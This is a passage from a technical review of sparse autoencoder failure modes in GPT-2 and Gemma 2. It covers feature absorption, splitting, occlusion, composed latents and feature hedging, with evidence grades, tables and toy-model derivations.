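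GPT-2 has had much less attention. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs a projection test on GPT-2 SAEs with 24,576 decoder directions, using first letters and other concept families, which makes it one of the few tests to go beyond spelling. It compares ordinary SAEs with a new design over a range of matched sparsities, so it could show whether the effect of L0 in Gemma also appears in GPT-2. But it uses only one width, so it can't test the effect of width, and it doesn't use ablation, so it can't show that GPT-2 relies on the latents it counts as absorbing.

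Small models also pose a problem for the first-letter task. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their label-based measures, including absorption, behaved quite differently in Pythia-160M than in Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that small models represent properties such as spelling less robustly. GPT-2 small is about the same size as Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 study partly addresses this by excluding letters for which the probe's F1 is 0.6 or lower, but a probe can detect a letter even when the model makes little use of it.

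The evidence for absorption of first letters in Gemma 2 2B gets the highest of the four grades. Absorption appears in a released suite and changes with width and L0 as the toy model predicts, and the control in the "short" example showed no significant effect. The evidence for capitalisation gets the third grade at best, because only the projection test found the symptom. The GPT-2 evidence can't get more than the second grade, because it comes from SAEs trained for a study rather than from either public GPT-2 suite. Running the ablation test on those suites would take little compute, but the result would be informative only if GPT-2 can name first letters reliably enough.

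## Testing for feature splitting and for features that are crowded out

The absorption test has to find every latent that contributes meaningfully to detecting a letter before it can look for cases those latents miss. If it finds more than one, the feature for that letter may have split. A split is harmless if its parts are recognisable, like separate latents for capital and lowercase L. Splitting is harder to justify when a single yes-or-no feature breaks into many latents with no clear meaning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) call this over-splitting in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

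Other researchers define or assess splitting differently. Cao and colleagues use "splitting" for cases where the SAE learns parts, such as "punctuation mark and comma", without learning a general latent for punctuation. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers a split desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction, and undesirable if it produces something like dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Counting splits therefore tells us little unless we also check what the latents respond to.

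### Adding one latent at a time

Chanin and colleagues count splits with the k-sparse probes from the absorption test. They rank the latents by their weights in an L1-penalised probe, then add them to the k-sparse probe one at a time, up to 15. Each latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as another part of the split.

The two L latents come from the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L", such as the first token of "LIFT" or "Louise". Adding the second latent to the probe raises F1 by about 0.08, and each later latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, no added latent raises F1 by as much as 0.01, so the test detects no split.

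The small later gains help distinguish splitting from absorption. A latent that has absorbed the letter for one word can improve the probe only on that word and its variants, so it rarely passes the threshold.

The same threshold makes the test unreliable for severe over-splitting. Suppose a feature breaks into 40 latents that never fire on the wrong words, each covering a different fortieth of the right ones. With k latents, recall is k/40 and

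F1 = 2k / (40 + k)

The twelfth latent raises F1 by just over 0.03 and the thirteenth by slightly less than 0.03, so the test stops at 12 latents. Together these cover 30% of the words. The projection test for absorption could then count the other 28 latents as absorbing latents, although there is no general latent for them to absorb.

### How splits vary with L0 and width

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0, as predicted. They show this in a plot and describe no trend with width. This is evidence of the highest grade for recognisable splits of first letters, because the SAEs are public, the number of splits changes with L0, and a letter like N shows no splitting.

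Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give exact counts for SAEs they trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. They trained each design with five random seeds. One design, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions. C²R is their addition to BatchTopK.

| Design | Latents per letter | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Matryoshka | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
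| OrtSAE | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| C²R | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |

A count of 1 means no split. If the average covers all 26 letters, the designs use only 1 to 2.5 extra latents each for the whole alphabet. The ranges for splitting overlap, so this comparison is weak evidence that any design splits less than another. The difference in absorption is clearer, with BatchTopK having the most. First letters may be a poor place to look for splits at this L0 because few occur.

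The best latent for a feature may not improve steadily as SAEs get wider. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) follows one-letter prefixes, such as "a", and the two-letter prefixes they contain across SAEs of nine widths, trained on Gemini rather than Gemma. For several letters, the best latent for the one-letter prefix works well in narrow SAEs, worse at middle widths and better again in wide ones. If the same happens in Gemma, a comparison of two widths could show either a rise or a fall, depending on which two the researcher picks. A fall in one latent's F1 could also reflect absorption as well as splitting.

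Another approach is to take a latent in a narrow SAE and find the most similar latents in a wider one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how this can mislead. It used SAEs trained on embeddings (numerical summaries) of astronomy texts. A latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star, appeared in SAEs of every size. In the largest SAE, the matching procedure also linked it to a latent for Lyman break galaxies and one for a family of cosmological models. These two latents were very unlike the star latent and each other, so they weren't parts of it. This kind of matching needs a minimum similarity, and someone has to check that the matched latents are related in meaning.

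Lieberum and colleagues listed a better understanding of feature splitting among the open problems for Gemma Scope. Researchers could use its SAEs at six widths to test for a dip at middle widths.

### Why training permits splits

Jin and colleagues attribute feature splitting to sparsity penalties being computed separately for each sample. If a feature is present on 200 samples with a strength of 1, and one latent fires on all of them, the L1 penalty is 200. If two latents point the same way and each fires on a different 100 of those samples, the total penalty is still 200, and one latent is still active per sample. Neither L1 nor TopK therefore discourages splitting the feature.

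Their remedy adds a penalty on each latent's activations across the batch, equal to the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty is √200, or about 14, for the single latent and 10 + 10 = 20 for the two halves. It applies only to latents with similar decoder directions, because otherwise it would also push unrelated features together. However, it does not distinguish a meaningless division from a useful one, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features with similar directions.

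Some splits lower L0. In a toy model from *Interpretability as Compression*, an SAE can represent two yes-or-no features, A and B, with two latents or with three that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. If each feature is independently present on 20% of samples, L0 is 0.40 with two latents and 0.36 with three. The paper proposes using description length, the amount of information needed to specify the activations, to decide whether to split.

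### A supervised reference for GPT-2 small

First letters are convenient labels, but GPT-2 rarely has to name a word's first letter. Makelov and colleagues instead used indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some of its attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) detect the repeated name and its position. Their output steers later heads, called name movers, away from that name, so the name movers copy the other one.

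Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

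a ≈ average + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

They calculated these vectors from 20,000 prompts, separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs of 26 heads, and used the result as a reference for SAEs in three tests:

- Approximation. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and see how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct name over the repeated one remains. Then remove the reconstructions, which should damage that preference as much as replacing the activations with their average does.
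- Control. Change one attribute by removing some latents and adding others, and check whether GPT-2 makes the same prediction as when it receives the activation from a prompt where that attribute really is different.
- Interpretability. Calculate how well each latent's firing matches a simple description, such as "the repeated name is John", using F1.

They trained some SAEs only on activations from the task and others on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

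| Dictionary | Approximation | Control | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Good | Over 80% agreement after swapping one vector | Perfect by construction |
| L1 SAEs, task data | Good | Markedly worse than supervised | Many latents with F1 above 0.8 |
| Gated and TopK SAEs, task data | No scores plotted | Competitive with supervised, especially TopK | Latents chosen by F1 give somewhat less competitive edits |
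| L1 SAEs, OpenWebText | Poor | Often needs changes to 32 or more latents | Many clear latents among those that fire on the task |

In the 2024 version of the paper, which tested only L1 SAEs, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs performed worse than the supervised dictionaries. They revised this conclusion after seeing the results for Gated and TopK SAEs. But the conditions were unusually favourable for these SAEs, because they were trained only on data from the task, and the TopK SAEs used exactly three active latents, the same number as the supervised dictionary.

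Public SAE suites are trained on general text, so the OpenWebText row is closer to them, and its results are much less encouraging. The 2024 version includes a control in which the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains on task data. Edits with these random directions worked about as well as edits with the OpenWebText SAEs. Poor training may explain part of this, because between 20% and 90% of the latents in the OpenWebText SAEs were dead. But Makelov and colleagues also tried TopK SAEs trained on general data for a small story-writing model, and edits that changed as many as eight latents still didn't match the supervised edits.

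### One attribute, many latents

Over-splitting appeared in the queries of one name mover, head 0 of layer 10. A query is the vector that determines which earlier tokens a head attends to. The names can appear in only two orders, so two latents would be enough. SAEs trained on the task consistently used ten or more, each firing on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning.

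Overfitting could explain the fragments, since the training set was small. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds and on different samples, and found that their latents for order resembled each other more than chance would predict, so the fragments aren't entirely specific to one training run.

A toy model produces the same behaviour even with unlimited data. Each sample is one of two opposite points in a 100-dimensional space, chosen by coin flip, plus noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Both points are at a distance of 2 from the origin, and a classifier can tell the two groups apart more than 95% of the time. An SAE with only two latents learns one per group when λ is between about 1 and 3. But at every λ that Makelov and colleagues compared, they could construct an SAE with 1,000 partly random latents that had a lower loss than the best two-latent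 SAE of this form. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

This may be because most of the variation in the toy data is noise. The coin flip contributes 4 to the average squared length of an activation, and the noise contributes 100. Two latents that capture the coin flip perfectly leave almost all of the noise unexplained, and the fragments can reconstruct some of it.

GPT-2's queries could work the same way, with each fragment capturing some other property of its prompts. One could test this by shrinking the variation that the three attributes don't explain and retraining the SAE, but Makelov and colleagues report no such experiment. Over-splitting in GPT-2 therefore gets the third grade.

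### A strong feature can hide a weak one

The same queries contain both names, and removing either one changes GPT-2's preference for the correct name by about 0.5, compared with a normal preference of about 3.3. Yet the SAEs found latents for most of the possible next names but very few of the repeated ones, which Makelov and colleagues call occlusion.

They tried to rule out poor settings by varying the width from 1,024 to 8,192 latents and λ over a hundredfold range. They used 100,000 training prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order. At the best setting, 85% of the next names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5. For repeated names, the figure never exceeded about 10% (22 of 216).

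The supervised vectors for next names are slightly longer than those for repeated names. Length matters because leaving out a feature of strength x adds x² to the reconstruction error, so a feature that is 20% stronger adds 44% more. To test whether length explains which features the SAE finds, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing share of the next-name vector from each activation and retrained the SAE. As that share rose, the SAE found fewer features for next names and more for repeated names. This is unusually direct evidence, because they changed the suspected cause inside real activations and the failure changed with it.

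They also built toy activations by adding two random vectors, one from a stronger set and one from a weaker set, with average lengths copied from GPT-2. SAEs easily found a latent for each strong vector but had more trouble with the weak ones. This gap appeared when a match required an F1 of 0.9, but it shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds. In GPT-2, the gap is large even at 0.5. A difference in strength can therefore cause occlusion, but it probably isn't the only reason the effect is so large in GPT-2.

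Occlusion gets the second grade because the evidence comes from SAEs trained for the study on one head of GPT-2 small. The public GPT-2 suites cover other parts of the model, mainly the residual stream, where many more features of different strengths compete for latents.

### When the reference could be wrong

A supervised dictionary contains the variables its designers chose, so an SAE that doesn't match it may still be right. Makelov and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 stores a name as a large vector for the gender usually associated with it, plus a small correction for the individual name. An SAE that found these parts would have no latent close to the supervised vector for "Mary", yet it could describe the model just as well. An SAE could also represent each name as the sum of several latents shared with other names. Makelov and colleagues suspect their SAEs learned something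 like this.

They defend their choice of attributes by noting that Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 uses these three, and that the supervised vectors change its predictions as expected. The tests can also expose a bad choice, since a dictionary based on the first, second and third names in the sentence, which seems just as natural, reproduced GPT-2's behaviour poorly. A more flexible dictionary, with separate vectors for a name in first and second place, produced nearly the same reconstructions as the original.

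Makelov and colleagues designed the control test so that an SAE's latents don't have to match the reference one to one. For each prompt, a search picks whichever latents bring the activation closest to the target. They also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could make any edit by replacing the whole reconstruction. The approximation test doesn't use the attributes to judge an SAE, but they concede that the control test still depends on their choice of attributes, which defines the edits to attempt.

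This defence works better for occlusion than for over-splitting. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names may not belong in the best sparse description of GPT-2's activations, in which case using many latents for it isn't a mistake. The lack of a latent for each repeated name might be justified in a similar way if groups of latents represented those names together. But in the 2024 tests, the search could choose any latents and still failed to edit the repeated name in the name movers' queries, while the supervised vectors succeeded. The 2025 comparison, in which Gated and TopK SAEs did well, plots edits only to the next name and the order, so it doesn't show whether those designs avoid occlusion.

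## Testing for latents that combine independent features

In their control test, Makelov and colleagues had to allow for an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order. Such an SAE could reconstruct GPT-2's activations without a latent for any single name. Training may favour this kind of SAE because it needs fewer active latents on each token.

### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain the incentive with coloured shapes. Suppose a model has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all at right angles. Every input has one colour and one shape, each with a strength of 1. An SAE can describe these inputs in two ways:

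| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | L1 penalty per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 6 | 2 | 2λ |
| One latent for each combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. In the larger one, the latent for blue squares adds the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions to the reconstruction. Its encoder can add the strengths of the two features and subtract 1, which gives a positive value for a blue square and zero or less for everything else. One fewer latent fires on every input than in the smaller dictionary, even though colour and shape are independent. Composed latents can therefore arise without the hierarchy that causes absorption or the correlation that causes hedging.

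The incentive to combine features has limits. An SAE needs 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones to represent ten colours and ten shapes, and without room for all 100 it can cover only the most common combinations. Combined latents also reconstruct less accurately when the strengths of their features vary. If blue has strength x and square has strength y, a latent that writes both equally leaves a squared error of at least (x − y)²/2.

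### Inventing one feature and losing another

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that a latent for a combination of features can also take the place of a latent for a real feature. Suppose a model has three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could use one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, leaving none for feature 3.

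This lowers the loss only if feature 3 is rare enough. With λ at 0.1 and all strengths at 1, the combined latent reduces the loss by about 0.06 each time features 1 and 2 occur together, but ignoring feature 3 adds about 0.90 each time it occurs. The combined latent therefore lowers the average loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 16 times as often as feature 3 occurs.

A wider SAE would have room for feature 3, but Till doubts that this solves the problem. If features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the SAE may use its extra latents to represent more mixtures of the two.

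The argument also provides another explanation for feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose in a dictionary of 512 latents. With 16,384 latents, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They conjectured that larger dictionaries find finer true features. Till suspects instead that the model has separate features for the word and for each subject, and that wider SAEs learn more combinations of them. Both accounts predict more latents with narrower meanings as width grows, so splitting alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

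### A toy test and the dispute over it

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested the argument in a very small case. The data have four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each sample contains one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally common. A small network compresses the features into two dimensions. It learns to store the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other.

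They then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, using a range of learning rates and penalties. In the first data set, the colour and shape in a sample always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which stand for combinations such as "blue square". Only one of the five SAEs shown for one setting found any of the planted directions. In the second data set, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

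Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that neither data set had the natural directions the experimenters assumed. In the first, equal strengths put every sample exactly on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the simplest description of the data. An SAE that learns them also has a smaller penalty. Chan argued similarly about the second data set, whose samples fill a square, and described the diagonals as its principal directions.

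Evan Anders agreed that the true features of the first data set weren't the ones he had intended, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. He wished he had started with the second data set, and he no longer thought this design was the best way to study the problem.

The results on a third data set are harder to dismiss, because 75% of its samples contain only one feature, so the SAE often sees each feature alone. More of the SAEs found the planted directions, but others still didn't. We can compare the three cases by calculating the average L1 penalty for a perfect reconstruction with each set of directions, assuming that the network stores all four features at equal length.

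| Data | Planted directions | Diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, equal strengths | 1.00λ | 0.71λ | Mostly combinations |
| One colour and one shape, independent strengths | 1.00λ | 0.94λ | Almost always combinations |
| 75% of samples with one feature alone, independent strengths | 0.63λ | 0.77λ | Planted features in some runs, combinations in others |

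The second row supports Chan's conclusion but not the reason given for it. Samples spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so the square has no principal directions. The diagonals still lower the penalty by about 6%.

In the third row, the planted directions have the lower penalty, so an SAE that learns combinations has probably got stuck in a poor solution. Till had noticed a similar problem in the first experiment, where few SAEs reached the lowest possible loss, and suspected that the very small number of dimensions caused it. Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger dictionaries trained on more features got stuck less often.

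Another reader questioned whether any SAE could recover the planted directions, since the experimenters chose them arbitrarily and the same samples could come from other directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives the general form of this problem. If activations are a dictionary A times a list of strengths z, then for any invertible matrix M,

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

Infinitely many dictionaries therefore fit equally well, and the usual way to choose among them is to require sparse strengths. This defence of the SAE works for the first data set, where the diagonals give the sparsest description. The defence is weaker for the second, because the edges of the square reveal the planted axes, and the two coordinates vary independently only along those axes. The samples contain enough information to find the planted features, but the L1 penalty favours the diagonals.

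The second data set is therefore a real example of composed latents, but a very special one, because two colours and two shapes give as many combinations as features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features in larger sets, where each combination is much rarer than its parts. The autoencoders in the 2022 Conjecture report recovered 512 planted features, which gives this expectation some support.

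### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues looked for signs of composition in language models by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and L0 values between 35 and 44. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one.
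2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, label the latent novel. Otherwise, label it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the narrower SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrower SAE that passes the threshold, and swap each linked group for its counterpart.

Adding a novel latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one usually lowers the error, which means the narrower SAE was missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE has no similar latent. When this latent fires, the narrower SAE's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. Adding all the novel latents reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%.

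Adding a reconstruction latent usually raises the error, because the SAE then represents the same information twice. Swapping the linked groups avoids this duplication and almost always lowers L0. The wider SAE therefore uses part of its extra width to represent information the narrower SAE already represents, but with fewer active latents, as the composition argument predicts. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents passed the threshold, so chance differences between SAEs are unlikely to explain the novel latents.

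They repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The results were similar, but only with a threshold of 0.4. They chose both thresholds after looking at how similarity related to the change in error.

The fourth step of the argument concerns composition, and its evidence is that some latents in the wider GPT-2 SAEs are linked to several latents in the narrower one. A "blue square" latent would have such links, but the test could easily miss it because a link requires a cosine similarity of 0.7. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely qualifies. A clearly uneven mixture reaches the threshold with at most one of them. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so the method would label it novel. We would also expect a real feature that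 resembles several others to be linked to several latents.

### A second SAE for the decoder directions

For a more direct test, Leask and colleagues trained a Meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The Meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilds each direction from about four of them on average. Because there are so few meta-latents, each has to be useful for many decoder directions.

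The Meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than we would expect if the directions were unrelated. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. The 45% that the Meta-SAE left unexplained could be noise in the decoder, structure that it failed to find, or something specific to each latent.

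Many of the parts seem to make sense:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check this on a larger scale, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one SAE latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latent descriptions therefore contain information about the latent, but a readable breakdown doesn't prove that GPT-2 has separate features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that even SAEs with some parts frozen at random values produce interpretable latents.

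The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a narrower SAE trained on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from SAEs of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of latents in smaller ones.

### Two explanations for the same direction

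The conclusion describes the directions correctly, but it doesn't resolve an ambiguity present in every Meta-SAE breakdown. A "blue square" latent would split into the same parts whether the SAE merged two features or the model has its own feature for blue squares.

Till had proposed a test with the same weakness, which was to check whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is approximately the sum of a direction for "the" and one for mathematical prose. If such sums held consistently, Till would conclude that splitting is an artefact of SAEs. But a model could plausibly store a real feature for the combination near that sum, because most of what later layers do with "the" and with mathematical prose is also appropriate for the combination.

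Einstein isn't a combination of features that vary freely, as colour and shape do. Every mention of Einstein is a mention of a scientist, and the name always starts with E. This is the hierarchy that produces absorption. A latent that only combined the parts should also respond to Paul Ehrlich, another famous German scientist whose surname begins with E. If the Einstein latent responds only to him, it contains something missing from the list of parts. Levinson (2026) builds on this work in *MetaSAEs* and accepts that Einstein may deserve his own latent.

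A control that could separate the two explanations has to use the activations as well as the decoder. It needs four sets of prompts that differ only in two properties. With the average activation for each set, a researcher would calculate

a(blue square) − a(blue circle) − a(red square) + a(red circle)

If the model represents colour and shape separately, each colour and shape direction is added once and subtracted once, so the result is zero. If the model also has a feature for blue squares, that feature appears only in the first term and doesn't cancel. An SAE latent for blue squares would match no feature of the model in the first case, but could match one in the second.

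Real activations won't cancel exactly, because the model rescales them and words affect one another in many ways. The researcher would therefore compare the remainder with the remainders for pairs of properties that have no combined latent. Ablation could then show whether the model uses the remainder. The method suits properties that can occur in any combination, such as the language and topic of a text. It doesn't work for Einstein, because nobody can vary his profession while leaving everything else the same.

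Nobody appears to have published this control for a GPT-2 or Gemma SAE. The closest experiments keep the language model the same and change the SAE's training.

### Changing the training instead

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Meta-SAEs on the decoders of two kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The Meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder but only 42% in the Matryoshka decoder. Gemma's features were the same in both cases, so some of the structure shared among latents must depend on how the SAE was trained. This structure could come from absorption as well as composition, because absorption also adds general directions to specific latents. In the same study, the Matryoshka design reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at an L0 of 40.

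The main measure of composition in that study is simpler. It takes each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other decoder direction and averages these values over the dictionary. The nine colour-and-shape latents would score 0.5, because pairs such as "blue square" and "blue circle" share a feature, while the six separate latents would score zero. Matryoshka SAEs also scored substantially lower than the other designs on this measure. Jin and colleagues adopted it and reported the best results for their own method, C²R.

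A high score can also come from absorption or from real features with similar directions. A low score doesn't rule out composition, because in the toy model from Anders and colleagues, the four combinations are at right angles or opposite to one another, just like the four planted features. A dictionary of the combinations therefore gets the same score as a dictionary of the planted features. C²R also penalises latents that have similar decoder directions, so it is partly trained to lower this score.

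Because of the same geometry, penalising decoder directions that aren't at right angles, as Till had suggested, doesn't solve the problem. When Anders and colleagues tried this in their toy model, the SAEs either learned the same combinations or some of their decoder directions collapsed onto one another. In a quick test reported in the comments on Till's post, a penalty of this type lowered the reconstruction score of an SAE for a one-layer language model only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. Till had expected a much larger drop if the model's features weren't close to perpendicular. The test didn't measure whether the new latents matched the model's features better.

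Levinson penalises decomposable latents directly. A small Meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, and each main latent pays a penalty that grows as the Meta-SAE rebuilds its decoder direction more accurately:

penalty = exp(−error/σ²)

Here the error is the squared distance between the direction and its reconstruction, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades. Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. At the best setting, an average measure of how strongly pairs of latents fire together fell by 7.5%, and an automatic interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A control with both SAEs but no penalty showed no systematic effect, so the changes come from the penalty. Results for Gemma 2 9B were less clear, partly because the SAEs hadn't finished training.

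The examples suggest that the penalty mostly split latents that fired on either of two meanings, rather than composed latents, which fire only when both of their parts are present. In GPT-2, an ordinary latent for "too" fired on both "too hot" and "me too", and the new SAE had a separate latent for each sense. In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and one for web browsing.

The experiment also had no planted features, so we can't tell whether the penalty removed latents that combined independent features or latents for real features with similar directions. Levinson found that too strong a penalty made latents fire together more often and raised reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. He attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

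Composed latents therefore get the third grade in both GPT-2 and Gemma. The evidence in Gemma is weaker, because the stitching experiment there mainly shows that the narrower SAE is incomplete, and the other results rely on similarity between decoder directions. Gemma Scope's SAEs at six widths would allow a better test. A researcher could look for latents that fire only on particular combinations of language and topic, check each with the four-prompt comparison, and count how many inventions appear as the dictionary grows.

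## Testing for mixtures of correlated features

An SAE learns composed latents because firing one latent is sparser than firing two. It may also mix features because one of them has no latent of its own. If the missing feature tends to occur with a feature that does have a latent, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by adding some of the missing feature's direction to that latent. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature hedging". They expect it in nearly every language-model SAE, because even very wide dictionaries seem to miss features, and nearly every feature is probably correlated with some others.

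### One latent for two features

The smallest example has a parent feature, a child feature and an SAE with a single latent. The parent fires alone on 30% of samples and with the child on 10%. The child never fires alone. Both features have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. Ideally, the latent would learn only the parent.

To find what it learns instead, Chanin and colleagues use a tied SAE, in which the latent uses the same unit-length direction for encoding and decoding. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the parent's, measured towards the child's. The SAE projects each activation onto the latent's direction, and the squared error is the squared length of the remainder.

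- When the parent fires alone, the error is sin²θ.
- When both fire, the activation has a squared length of 2. Its component along the latent is cos θ + sin θ, which squares to 1 + sin 2θ, so the error is 1 − sin 2θ.

The average error over all samples is therefore

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.3 sin 2θ = 0.2 cos 2θ, so tan 2θ = 2/3

and θ is about 17 degrees. Expressed as a mixture, the best latent is about 77% parent and 23% child. Its average error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that matches the parent exactly.

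If the parent fires alone with probability p and with the child with probability q, the latent leans toward the child by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2q/p. The angle is zero only if the child never fires. Otherwise, some lean always lowers the total error, because a small θ (in radians) adds about pθ² to the error when the parent fires alone but removes about 2qθ when both fire, and the reduction is larger if θ is small enough. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, the latent leans by 40 degrees, which is almost an equal mixture.

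A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child fires only when the parent does, so a latent tilted towards the child fires no more often than one that isn't. By the same calculation, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 changes the best angle by less than a quarter of a degree.

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs without tying the two maps. In one run the parent fired on 25% of samples, and the child fired on a fifth of those. The formula predicts that the latent's cosine similarity with the child should be 0.24 times its similarity with the parent. The trained SAE had a ratio of about a quarter, in both the encoder and the decoder. Other relations between the two features gave different mixtures:

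| Relation | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The main feature alone | No mixture to remove |
| Second feature fires only with the main one | The main feature plus some of the second | None |
| Positively correlated | The main feature plus some of the second | Can remove the mixture if the correlation is weak |
| Negatively correlated | The main feature minus some of the second | None |

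The penalty helps with an ordinary positive correlation because the second feature sometimes fires alone, and a mixed latent would then fire too, increasing the penalty. Subtracting a feature never makes the latent fire more often, so the penalty has no effect on negative mixtures. These mixtures could be common in language, where most topics make most other topics less likely.

In the independent case, the SAE still represented the second feature in its decoder bias c, a constant offset. The bias learned that feature's direction at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average strength over all samples.

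### Telling hedging from absorption

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. A parent and child feature instead produce absorption with two latents, so the same pair can cause either mixing or absorption, depending on the width of the dictionary.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
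| Relation required | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| General latent's encoder | Leans away from the specific feature | Leans towards a positively correlated feature |
| General latent's decoder | Stays correct | Leans the same way as the encoder |

The last two rows matter for testing. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so we would expect a high cosine similarity between them whether or not the latent is mixed. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes hedging as a mismatch between the two. It found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 in public SAEs for Pythia-160M and took this as evidence that hedging doesn't explain its results.

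For the same reason, nobody can detect hedging by inspecting a single latent. A mixed latent is as consistent as a correct one. The test has to show what the latent would look like if the missing feature had its own latent.

### Growing a trained dictionary

This is why Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained SAE and compare it with a copy that trains on the same text without them. For each old latent i, let δᵢ be its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the copy. With L old latents and N new ones, the hedging degree is

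h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

P_new keeps the part of the shift that lies in the space spanned by the N new decoder directions, and P_rand does the same for N random directions. The subtraction matters because random directions also capture a fair amount of the shift. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of a random shift.

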